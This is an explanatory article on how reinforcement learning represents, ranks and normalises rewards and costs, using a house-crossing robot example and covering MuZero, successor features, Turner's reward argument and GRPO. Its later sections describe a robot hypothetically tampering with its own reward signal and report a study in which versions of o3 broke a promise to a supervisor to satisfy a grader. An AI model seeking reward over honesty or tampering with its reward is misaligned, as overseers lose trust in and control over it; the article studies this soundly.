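# Costs and rewards in reinforcement learning: how they are represented, specified and misspecified

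## Reward, cost, return and value

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns how to act from numerical scores for its actions. The agent tries actions without being shown the correct ones, and the learning method adjusts its behaviour so that the total score grows over time. In the *Introduction* to their textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) single out two features that distinguish reinforcement learning from other machine learning: the agent searches by trial and error, and an action can affect rewards that arrive much later. For example, a chess program may win on move 60 because of a pawn it gave up on move 12.

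The mathematics goes back to the 1950s, when Richard Bellman worked out how to compute a best course of action by splitting it into steps, a method he named dynamic programming. Control engineers, robot-motion planners and reinforcement learning researchers all build on it, but they use different terms and opposite signs, so a reward in one field is a negative cost in another.

The numbers matter because a learning method optimises for whatever scores best. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that even a perfect optimiser is only as good as the measure it optimises. If a bad way of driving scores better than a good one, a better optimiser will find the bad way more reliably.

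### The Markov decision process

The standard description of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) lists six components of an MDP: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a transition function, a distribution of starting states and a discount factor.

A state describes the situation at one moment, and an action is anything the agent can choose to do in it. Both can be concrete or abstract. In a later chapter of the textbook, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto's examples of actions range from setting motor voltages to going to graduate school. The steps don't have to last equal amounts of time; they can be successive stages of a decision.

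The transition function, p(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. Sutton and Barto illustrate it with a robot that collects empty cans and whose battery is either high or low. If the robot searches for cans on a low battery, the battery stays low with some probability, and otherwise it runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) explains that control engineers tend to describe the same transitions by writing the next state as a fixed function of the present state and action, plus a disturbance.

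"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state rather than a claim about the world. The state has to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. If a robot's wheels pick up mud that matters ten steps later, the state has to record that the wheels are muddy.

The reward function, R(s, a, s′), assigns a number to each step, and larger is better. The can-collecting robot gets 1 for each can and −3 for each rescue. The reward is always a single number, however complex the states and actions are. Fields differ in how much attention they give to where that number comes from. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts engineers, who typically take the objective as given and look for a good policy, with economists, who put most of their effort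 into estimating objectives from data.

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step the reward is delayed.

### A robot with two routes

For example, a robot has to cross a house. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching its goal and incurs a step cost c for every move. The short route takes 4 moves and crosses a rug, which the robot dirties at a cost of d. The long route takes 8 moves and does no damage. The robot can also press stop at the start, which ends the trip with a return of 0.

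In the MDP, the states are the squares along the two routes plus a final state in which the trip is over. Nothing is random, so every transition has probability 1. The reward is −c for an ordinary move, −c − d for the move across the rug, and 10 − c for the move that reaches the goal.

### Policies, trajectories and returns

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions, given what it observes. It is written π(a | s), the probability of choosing action a in state s. "Always take the short route" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin at the start". A trajectory is one sequence of states and actions from start to finish. One policy can produce many trajectories if either the environment or the policy involves chance.

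The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory:

G = r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … + r_T

where r₁ is the reward for the first step and r_T the reward for the last. For the robot this gives:

| Trajectory | Return | With c = 1 and d = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | 10 − 4c − d | 4 |
| Long route | 10 − 8c | 2 |
| Stop at once | 0 | 0 |

With these numbers, the short route is better despite the dirty rug, because the long route's four extra moves have a total cost of 4 and the rug has a cost of only 2. Other values of c and d can change which route is better.

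With a discount factor the return becomes

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes two purposes of discounting. It keeps the total reward finite when a task never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. Discounting also favours reaching rewards sooner. Murphy calculates that, at γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth about 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. With γ = 0.95, the interaction would then last about 20 steps on average, or two seconds if each step takes a tenth of a second.

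Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, call discounting "a kind of mathematical hack", arguing that the factor has little meaning in engineering terms. Discounting can reverse the ranking of two trajectories. For tasks that never end, the average reward per step is an alternative. For tasks that always end, γ can be 1, as in the table above.

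### Value, action value and advantage

A return belongs to one finished trajectory. The agent has to choose before the trajectory exists, so what it needs is an expectation. The value of a state s under a policy π is the return the agent can expect from that state onward:

V(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | start in s, follow π ]

The E stands for the average over everything that chance might do. On the robot's short route chance does nothing, so the value of a square is just the sum of the rewards still to come. Suppose the rug lies under the third move, with c = 1, d = 2 and no discounting:

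| Move | Reward for the move | Value before it | Value after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | −1 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 (rug) | −3 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 (goal) | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The third move has the worst reward on the route but leads to the square with the highest value. The fourth has the best reward but leads to a state worth 0, since there is nothing left to collect. Reward and value also differ in a grid that Sutton and Barto use, where one special square gives a reward of 10 and another gives 5. For an agent that moves at random, with γ at 0.9, the values of these squares are 8.8 and 5.3. The first square is worth less than its reward because it sends the agent close to the edge, where it tends to bump into the wall and receive −1 each time, while the second is worth more than its reward because it sends the agent somewhere more favourable.

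In every row of the robot's table, the value before the move equals the reward plus the value after it. For the rug, 6 = −3 + 9. With chance and discounting included, this is the Bellman equation:

V(s) = E[ r + γV(s′) ]

The Bellman equation relates the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it, so an algorithm can work out values one step at a time without listing whole trajectories. This is useful because the agent receives rewards from its environment but has to estimate values from experience.

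The action value, Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a now and follows π afterwards. Subtracting the state's value gives the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An action's advantage is how much better it is than what the policy would do on average. Suppose the robot tosses a coin to choose between the two routes and then keeps to its choice. Its starting square has a value of 3, the average of the short route's return of 4 and the long route's return of 2, although no single trip returns 3. Setting out on the short route has an action value of 4, so its advantage is +1. The long route has an advantage of −1, and stopping, which this policy never does, has an advantage of −3. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, the advantages average to zero, as they do for any policy.

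Advantages depend on the policy. If the robot always takes the short route, the starting square has a value of 4, so the short route now has an advantage of 0, the long route −2 and stopping −4. None of these is positive, so the robot would gain nothing by switching. A policy is optimal if no action in any state has a positive advantage, which means that no other policy has a higher value from any state. A whole trajectory can also have an advantage, which is its return minus a baseline. If the baseline is the average of the three returns 4, 2 and 0, which is 2, the trajectories have advantages of 2, 0 and −2.

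Newcomers often confuse the reward with the objective. Powell, in *Notational conflicts in the RL literature*, criticizes the standard MDP model for listing the single-step reward but not the objective, which is to find the policy with the best expected total reward. The distinction affects what the robot does. It gets −1 for its first step on either route and 0 for pressing stop, so it would press stop every time if it considered only the next reward (γ = 0). Knox and colleagues note that one can observe the return of a trajectory but never the expected return of a policy, so in practice one estimates the expected return by running the policy many times and averaging the returns.

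### Cost as negative reward

In golf, fewer strokes are better, so Sutton and Barto model a hole with a reward of −1 for each stroke. The value of any spot on the course is then minus the number of strokes still needed. In their example, a golfer who uses only a putter needs six strokes from the tee, so the tee has a value of −6.

Control engineers and planners work in the golfer's convention. They minimise a total cost, and reinforcement learning researchers maximise a total reward. Dictionaries between the two exist: Bertsekas (2018), in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, pairs the terms one by one, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) has a similar table. The main entries are these, with ℓ for the cost of a single step:

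| Reinforcement learning | Control theory | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and environment | Controller and plant | Same thing |
| Policy | Feedback law | Same thing |
| Reward r | Stage cost ℓ | r = −ℓ |
| Return G | Accumulated cost | Opposite sign |
| Value V | Cost-to-go J | V = −J |
| Maximise | Minimise | Same best policy |

In Knox and colleagues' table of terms from different fields, the score of a whole trajectory corresponds to "utility" in utility theory and roughly to "fitness" in evolutionary algorithms. The match with fitness is inexact because a policy's fitness may be its mean score over a sample of trajectories, whereas reinforcement learning researchers mean the true expectation. Notation also differs between fields. Powell notes that x is the state in control theory and the decision in mathematical programming.

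Georgiev and colleagues prove that the change of sign is harmless whenever the total is linear in the step costs, as it is for plain sums, discounted sums, long-run averages and the expected values of all of these. Flipping the sign of every step then flips the sign of the total, so the policy with the smallest cost is the one with the largest reward. The robot's three returns of 4, 2 and 0 become costs of −4, −2 and 0, and the short route is still best. If the total is not linear, the change of sign can change which policy is best. For example, a robot that minimised its largest single step cost would press stop, because either route includes a step that costs at least 1. If the signs were flipped and the robot maximised its largest single reward, it would take either route, because both end with a reward of 9.

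So the choice of sign is mostly a matter of taste, but some of the habits that come with it make a practical difference. Costs in control are usually positive and fall to zero at the target. In the planning problems that Georgiev and colleagues describe, the task ends only at the goal, and a robot that never gets there accumulates an infinite cost. A planner therefore doesn't need the reward of 10 for arrival, because the short route costs 4 + 2 = 6 and the long one costs 8. If the stop button is put back, at a cost of 0, stopping is better than either route. The reinforcement learning designer avoids this by rewarding the robot for arriving, and then has to decide how large the reward should be.

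Georgiev and colleagues distrust that freedom. Costs in engineering usually stand for time, energy, distance or money, whereas designers, they argue, tend to invent rewards to "motivate" the robot and then adjust them until it behaves as intended. They would prefer everyone to optimise what they call truecost, in physical units. That preference is sensible, but control engineers make up numbers too. In the linear-quadratic regulator, a textbook control method that Vernade and colleagues use as an example, the cost adds a penalty for straying from the target to a penalty for large control actions, and the designer chooses the weights on both. The robot's d is also a chosen number, because one can measure how long four extra moves take but not how many moves a clean rug is worth.

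## Where an agent holds its rewards and costs

Suppose the owner of the house buys a more expensive rug after the robot is trained, and the cost of dirtying it rises from 2 to 5. The short route now returns 10 − 4 − 5 = 1 and the long route still returns 2, so the robot should switch to the long route. Whether it does depends on where, if anywhere, it holds the cost of dirtying the rug.

People use the word "reward" for three things that don't always match. The reward function is part of the training code, and for the robot it includes a line that gives −c − d for the move across the rug. The reward signal is the number that reaches the learning algorithm at each step. A broken dirt sensor could make that number −1 on the rug even though the designer meant it to be −3. The third is something the trained agent may contain that represents reward or cost, such as a stored number or a pattern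 of activity in a neural network. Editing the code changes the signal only while training continues, and it changes the agent's internal representation only in some designs.

### Planning with rewards

The simplest design is a planner that reads the reward function directly. It has a map of the house, calculates the return of each route and takes the one with the highest. If the owner changes d from 2 to 5 in the file, the robot takes the long route on its next trip without having to learn anything. The cost is represented explicitly, as a number that one can find and edit.

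Many agents have no reward function to read, so they learn to predict rewards from experience. A well-known example is DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. One network turns the current situation into an internal state. Another takes an internal state and a possible action, and predicts the next internal state and the reward. A third predicts the value of a state and which actions look promising there. MuZero searches through possible sequences of actions, adding up the predicted rewards and using the predicted value for everything beyond the point where the search stops. Its reward predictions are trained to match the rewards the agent actually received.

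If the cost of crossing the rug rises, such an agent goes on predicting −3 until new experience corrects the prediction. An engineer can't just edit the number, because it is spread over the weights of a network, and the value predictions also reflect the old cost. The learned model may also be inaccurate for the behavior that the new cost calls for. He et al. trained 80 MuZero agents on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout, and compared the returns that the learned models predicted with the true ones. The predictions got worse as the policy under evaluation moved further from the policies that had collected the data. A change in costs often requires such a shift in policy. For example, a robot that has taken the short route for months may have a poor model of the long one.

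Dreamer, another family of agents, instead uses predicted rewards during training. It learns a model of the world from real data, then improves its policy on trajectories that the model generates (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a recent version, Dreamer 4, to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, a task that takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent learned from recorded play without practising in the game itself. A small network called the reward head learned from the recordings to predict rewards. It then predicted a reward for every generated step, and the training method adjusted the policy to increase the predicted total.

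MuZero uses its reward predictions to choose each action, whereas Dreamer 4 uses them to train a policy that can then act without them. To change Dreamer's behaviour, an engineer would have to retrain the reward head on relabelled recordings and run the imagined practice again, but could keep most of what the model had learned about how the world works. Reusing the model is harder with MuZero, because it learns only what helps to predict rewards, values and the agent's own choices. If dirt on the rug had never reduced the reward, nothing in MuZero's training would have encouraged it to represent dirt, while a model that predicts video might well have done so. Some newer planners lie in between. For example, *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes a MuZero-like agent that divides its internal state into objects and learns to predict the next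 state as well as rewards.

### Stored returns and adjustable weights

A Q-learner stores only action values, which are expected returns. At the start, the robot would store 4 for the short route, 2 for the long route and 0 for stopping. None of these numbers is the cost of the rug, but the cost is implicit in the action values, because subtracting the value after the rug from the value before it gives the reward for that move, 6 − 9 = −3. This subtraction requires knowing which state follows the move, which a Q-learner doesn't store.

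It therefore has to learn the new reward by crossing the rug. Suppose that the robot always takes the route with the highest stored value, can't turn back halfway, and after each move replaces the old value with the reward plus the stored value of the next move. On the first trip after the change, the value of the rug move falls from 6 to 3. On the second trip, the value of the move before it falls from 5 to 2. On the third trip, the value of setting out on the short route falls from 4 to 1, below the long route's 2, so the robot switches after dirtying the expensive rug three times.

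Successor features avoid this delay by storing what will happen separately from what it is worth. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward for each step as a list of features φ multiplied by a list of weights w:

r = φ · w

The agent learns ψ, the discounted total of each feature that it can expect if it takes an action and then follows a given policy:

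ψ(s, a) = E[ φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + … ]

The action value is then Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w. For the robot, three features are enough, with weights of 10 for arriving, −1 for each move and −d for each dirty rug:

| Choice | Arrivals | Moves | Dirty rugs | Value at d = 2 | Value at d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Long route | 1 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

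When d changes, the robot multiplies the same totals by the new weights and immediately switches routes. Barreto and colleagues compare this to an animal that values food and water differently as it gets hungry or thirsty.

The totals describe only policies that the agent has already learned, so the robot can use new weights to choose the best of its known routes but not to find a new one. Barreto and colleagues partly get around this by letting the agent choose, in every state, the action with the highest value under any of its stored policies. They prove that the combined policy is at least as good as each stored one, apart from a loss of at most 2ε/(1 − γ) if the stored values are off by up to ε. With γ = 0.99, errors of 0.01 could lead to a loss as large as 2. The features also have to cover whatever the new cost depends on. For example, if the owner starts to mind noise at night, no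 weights on arrivals, moves and rugs can express that.

More recent work tries to learn the features instead of having a designer choose them. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) uses the term "behavioral foundation model" for an agent that trains without rewards and can then produce a nearly optimal policy as soon as it receives any of many different reward functions. According to *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one such method, forward-backward representations, could in theory handle any reward function. In practice, the number of features is limited. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the usual method fits the new reward as a weighted sum of the learned features, and the resulting policy is optimal if the fit is exact.

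An agent can also keep two critics, networks that estimate the expected total reward and the expected total cost. The robot's reward critic would estimate 6 for the short route and 2 for the long one, and its cost critic would estimate 1 dirty rug for the short route and 0 for the long one. These critics are equivalent to successor features with only two features, so if the penalty per dirty rug changes to 5, the short route's value can be recomputed as 6 − 5 × 1 = 1. Designers mostly use a cost critic to enforce a limit on the cost, through Lagrangian training, which adjusts the penalty during training. If a separate network chooses the actions, its choices stay the same until it has trained on the new numbers from the critics.

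### Policies that store no reward

A policy-gradient agent can do without any stored reward. It has a policy with adjustable parameters θ, and after each action the training method changes them by

Δθ = α · A · ∇ log π(a | s)

where α is a small constant, A is the advantage, and the last term is the direction in which θ has to move to make the action more likely. Suppose the robot has a single parameter that sets its probability of taking the short route, starting at one half, and α is 0.1. If it takes the short route, the advantage is +1 and θ rises by 0.05. If it takes the long route, the advantage is −1, and θ again rises by 0.05, because making the long route less likely makes the short one more likely. Either way the probability of the short route goes from 0.5 to about 0.512.

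After many trips, the robot takes the short route 99% of the time. It has stored only θ, and nobody could work out from θ that the goal's reward was 10 or the rug's penalty was 2. Deleting the reward function, along with any critic that supplied the advantages, would not change the robot's behavior. Raising the rug's penalty would not change it either, unless training resumed. If it did, θ would at first move back about fifty times more slowly than it had first moved up, partly because the robot now tries the long route only once in a hundred trips.

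### Turner's argument

This kind of agent is the basis of an argument by Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner objected to a common assumption that an agent trained on reward will, if it becomes intelligent enough, try to get as much reward as possible. One can set out his argument like this:

1. In policy-gradient training, reward determines the size and direction of updates to the network.
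2. An update strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action.
3. Those computations need not involve any representation of reward.
4. So training can produce an agent that gets a lot of reward without representing reward or seeking it.

For example, suppose a person presses a reward button whenever an agent puts trash in a bin. If the agent's network has been computing something like "there is trash in front of me, so pick it up", each press strengthens that rule. If the agent later learns that the button exists, its training still won't have strengthened any tendency to press it. And if the agent cares about trash, it has a reason not to press the button, since doing so might change what it cares about.

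Turner argues that selecting for agents that get high reward need not produce an agent that wants reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always goes along with reward. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, then training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected humans for leaving many descendants, but few people make that their main aim.

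I think it matters here how much the conclusion claims: the premises show that an agent need not seek reward.

Turner also made the stronger prediction that agents trained this way will not come to value reward above everything else. Whether this is true depends on which computations a network already contains when the rewards arrive, which the premises do not specify.

### Replies to Turner

The argument doesn't cover agents that plan with rewards, because reward or predicted reward directly affects which action they choose. Turner added a note in 2023 limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. A reply in the forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* gives two examples of systems that search for reward. AlphaGo chooses moves by their estimated chance of winning. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes several answers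 and a program returns the one that scores highest on a reward model, a network trained on human choices.

Planners can also differ in which reward they pursue. Suppose the robot could break into its own computer and set every future reward signal to 1,000. A planner that scores plans with its present reward function would assign no value to doing this, because that function rewards only arriving. An agent that has learned to predict the signal might score the same plan very highly, if its predictions were accurate for something it had never tried.

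Another reply in the discussion challenges the argument with a hypothetical choice between two levers, where only the left one gives a reward. A simple network trained by policy gradient learns to pull left. If the reward moves to the right lever after training has stopped, the network keeps pulling left, as Turner would expect. A second network gets the same training, but it receives its past rewards as input, and the reward moves many times during training. This network learns to switch levers after perhaps five failures, and still does so once its weights are frozen. The training method had no model of the environment, but it produced a policy that keeps track of reward and acts to get more of it. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025) reports a related finding in Llama 3 70B, a language model that can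 learn tasks from examples in its input.

Both networks are compatible with the claim that an agent need not seek reward, but the lever example shows that we cannot infer from the training method alone that an agent will not seek it. Turner has since conceded a similar point about language models. He had assumed that an agent would have no concept of reward early in training, so training would have no reward-seeking thoughts to strengthen. But language models have already learned about reward from text before their reinforcement learning starts. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

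Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents about what the grader, the program that scores the model's work, rewards. In some documents the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in others it was the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed for a coding task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

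Højmark and colleagues also tested the models on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more often as training went on, while their choices in conflicts between users and leadership changed little. The increase was smaller and less certain on some evaluations. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend more on its beliefs about reward. The late version also comes close to Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. After learning that the grader rewards honesty, it usually kept its promise at the expense of the task. But Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, so this doesn't show that the model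 would reliably choose reward elsewhere. The method also can't show whether a model pursues high scores for their own sake or as a means to something else.

### "Value neurons" in language models

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) searched for reward inside language models, in the hidden states that each layer passes to the next. Each hidden state is a long list of numbers, and they call each position in the list a neuron.

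Xu and colleagues trained a probe, a small separate network that reads the hidden state and predicts whether the model will answer correctly. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. They used temporal difference learning, which moves each prediction towards the one that follows it, and the last prediction towards the actual result. Then they ranked the neurons by the size of the probe's weights on them and removed the lowest-ranked ones from its input. The probe did about as well with less than 1% of the neurons as with all of them.

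The probe's performance depended on when it made its prediction. A standard measure is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong, where guessing would give 0.5. Before the model had written anything, this probability averaged 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks. Question length alone gave 0.62, and for the smallest model it beat the probe on both benchmarks. At the end of the answer, the probability for the probe was mostly above 0.8.

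Xu and colleagues then set the top 1% of value neurons in one layer to zero. In layer 2 of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this had the following effect on accuracy:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Recalling facts | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Recalling facts | 27.2% | 24.2% |

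Removing the value neurons lowered accuracy on MATH500, while removing the same number of random neurons made almost no difference. So the value neurons matter for reasoning, but it is less clear that this is because they carry an estimate of reward. In layer 5, removing them cut accuracy to 1.2%, which looks more like general damage to the model than the loss of one signal. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and warn that a probe trained on different answers might pick out different neurons, and that some of the chosen neurons may simply have unusually large activity.

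They also found many of the same value neurons in the base model, before any reinforcement learning. They compared the top 1% of neurons in the base model with the top 1% in each of two versions trained from it. In each comparison, 28–29% of the combined set appeared in both models, compared with 0.5% expected by chance. Reinforcement learning evidently didn't have to create this estimate of success from nothing.

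An estimate of success is not a representation of cost. The probe's reward was 1 for any correct answer, regardless of its length or how the model reached it, so the experiment included no costs for the neurons to represent. Even if it had, a value adds rewards and costs into a single total, and different combinations can give the same total. The robot's starting value of 4 could come from a goal worth 10 and a rug that costs 2, or from a goal worth 8 and a rug that costs nothing. To find a representation of cost, researchers would have to vary a cost while keeping the chance of success the same, find activity that changes with the cost, and show that altering this activity alters what the model chooses.

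*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* comes somewhat closer because it includes punishments. The researchers trained language models in mazes made of emoji with no obvious good or bad associations, rewarding one emoji and penalising another. They compared the models' internal activity on moves that led to each. The patterns for reward and punishment were nearly opposite, and adding the punishment pattern to a model's activity made it more likely to refuse requests and abandon lines of reasoning. The patterns had similar effects in models that had never seen the maze. But in the discussion of *How's it going*, a summary of the study, the author said they did not yet know whether the patterns follow the total reward of a whole trajectory, as a representation of the robot's costs would have to.

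## How trajectories are ranked by return

A reward function scores single steps, but designers usually care about whole courses of action. Together with a discount factor, the reward function also ranks trajectories that begin from the same start. The trajectory with the higher return ranks higher, and trajectories with equal returns tie. With c = 1 and d = 2, the robot's short route (return 4) ranks above the long route (2), which ranks above stopping (0).

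The ranking covers every pair of trajectories, including pairs the designer never thought about. For example, a trajectory in which the robot crosses the rug and stops after three moves, before reaching its goal, has a return of −5, so it ranks below one in which the robot never sets out.

The trajectories need the same starting state because return also depends on where the agent begins. A robot that starts one move from the goal gets a return of 9, which is more than it would get from either route, but a policy doesn't control where the robot starts.

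### Gambles over trajectories

An agent often can't choose a trajectory outright. It chooses a policy, and chance decides which trajectory follows. Muslimani and colleagues, whose Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how closely such rankings match a person's, illustrate this with a car that has three possible trajectories. Driving safely returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and crashing returns −50. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of

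0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4

The gamble therefore ranks below certain success but above staying parked.

Ranking gambles takes more information than ranking trajectories. If a crash returned −100, the three trajectories would stay in the same order, but the gamble would have an expected return of −1 and the car should stay parked. So a designer can rank every trajectory correctly and still get the wrong behaviour, because the gaps between the returns are the wrong size. Only the relative sizes of the gaps matter, since multiplying every return by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, leaves all the rankings unchanged.

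### Risk

Expected return does not depend on how widely the returns vary, so the agent is neutral to risk in return. A policy that always returned 4 would tie with the gamble, although the gamble ends in a crash one time in ten.

Such an agent can still be careful. If the designer considers a 10% chance of crashing unacceptable, any crash return below −90 will keep the car parked. But the spread of returns still has no effect of its own. Risk-sensitive criteria give it one. The gamble's returns have a standard deviation of 18, and some common criteria score it like this:

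| Criterion | Gamble | Parked | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 4 | 0 | Drive |
| Expected return minus half the standard deviation | −5 | 0 | Stay parked |
| Average of the worst 20% of outcomes | −20 | 0 | Stay parked |
| Worst possible outcome | −50 | 0 | Stay parked |

These criteria can make the best action depend on rewards already received. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin et al., 2022) describes an agent that receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses an action with a reward of 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its return is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it instead chooses 1 after receiving 0, and 0 after receiving 1, its return is always 1. An objective that subtracts more than 2 for each unit of variance favours the second policy. To follow that policy, the agent has to know its first reward, so the designer has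 to add past rewards to the state. An agent that maximises expected return doesn't need that information, because its choice can't change the first reward.

### How discounting reverses a ranking

Suppose moves are free (c = 0), dirtying the rug costs 2 on the second move of the short route, and the goal pays 10 on the last move of either route. Without discounting, the long route wins by 10 to 8. With a discount factor of 0.9, the returns are

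Short: −2 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.9³ = 5.49

Long: 10 × 0.9⁷ = 4.78

and the short route wins. The goal is four moves further away on the long route, and this delay now costs more than the rug.

Lowering the discount factor further, to 0.4, reverses the ranking again. The short route returns −0.16 and the long route 0.02, because the rug comes two moves before the goal, so its penalty is discounted less than the goal's reward. The short route is now worse even than stopping. Lowering the discount factor to make learning easier may therefore change what the agent should learn.

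### Total, discounted and average reward

For a task that never ends, one can also rank policies by their average reward per step. Suppose that somebody returns the robot to the start after each trip, and the trips go on forever. The short route then earns 8 every 4 moves and the long route 10 every 8 moves:

| Criterion | Short route | Long route | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward for one trip | 8 | 10 | Long |
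| Discounted reward for one trip, γ = 0.95 | 6.67 | 6.98 | Long |
| Discounted reward for one trip, γ = 0.9 | 5.49 | 4.78 | Short |
| Average reward per move over endless trips | 2 | 1.25 | Short |

Average reward favours the short route because a quicker trip lets the robot start the next one sooner, not because later rewards count for less, as they do under discounting. If there is only one trip to make, finishing early has no such benefit.

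Bowling and colleagues cover all these cases with one formula, whose discount factor can change from step to step. A constant factor below 1 gives discounted reward, a factor of 1 gives total or average reward, and a factor of 0 marks the end of an episode. They prefer one policy to another if the first policy's expected running total is at least as high as the second's from some step onward. On the robot's endless trips, the short route stays ahead from the fourth move on.

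This rule can separate policies that average reward treats as equal. Suppose a robot loses 1,000 in reward by breaking a vase on its first trip and then behaves perfectly. Its long-run average is the same as if it had never broken the vase, because the loss is spread over infinitely many moves, but its running total stays 1,000 lower.

### Comparing trajectories during training

A learning algorithm has only a few trajectories and their returns, rather than the full ranking, from which to determine which actions to make more likely. One common method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses a critic's predictions as the baseline. For a language model, this takes a lot of memory and compute because the critic is usually about as large as the model itself. The critic also has to predict a score that usually arrives only after the last word.

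*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that takes less compute and that many developers now use to train language models to reason. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a grader scores each one. Each answer is a trajectory, its score is its return, and the average score is the baseline. GRPO subtracts this baseline from each return, divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, and uses the result as the advantage of every word in that answer.

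For example, suppose the robot makes four trips, taking the short route twice and the long route once, and stopping at once on the other. With c = 1 and d = 2, the returns are 4, 4, 2 and 0. Their mean is 2.5 and their standard deviation is about 1.66:

| Trip | Return | Return minus mean | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 1.5 | 0.90 |
| Short | 4 | 1.5 | 0.90 |
| Long | 2 | −0.5 | −0.30 |
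| Stop | 0 | −2.5 | −1.51 |

The long route has a positive return but a negative advantage, so the update makes it less likely. *From Search to Signal* (2026) points out that this can happen to any answer whose reward is positive but below the group's average. In a group with returns of 2, 0, 0 and 0, the same route, with its return of 2, would have an advantage of +1.5 before the division.

Subtracting the mean is fairly uncontroversial. An alternative, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), compares each return with the average of the others, which gives 2, 2, −0.67 and −3.33. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that these values are the middle column multiplied by a constant, here 4/3, so the choice between the two methods only changes the size of the learning step.

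### What the division discards

Dividing by the standard deviation preserves the order of trajectories within a group, but it changes how much weight each group has relative to the others. It also changes the size of the gaps between trajectories, which determine which gambles are worth taking.

The car shows how this can go wrong. Consider groups of two in which one car drives and the other stays parked. The driving car succeeds in 90% of the groups and crashes in the rest, and its advantage is as follows:

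| | Drive succeeds | Drive crashes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash returns −50, no division | +5 | −25 | +2 |
| Crash returns −100, no division | +5 | −50 | −0.5 |
| Either, with division | +1 | −1 | +0.8 |

Without the division, the average advantage has the right sign in both cases. Dividing makes a crash count exactly as much as a success, however bad the crash is, so the car learns to drive if driving succeeds more than half the time. In larger groups that contain a success, a crash and a parked car, the advantages still depend partly on how bad the crash was. If a group has only two different returns, the advantages depend only on how many trajectories got each one.

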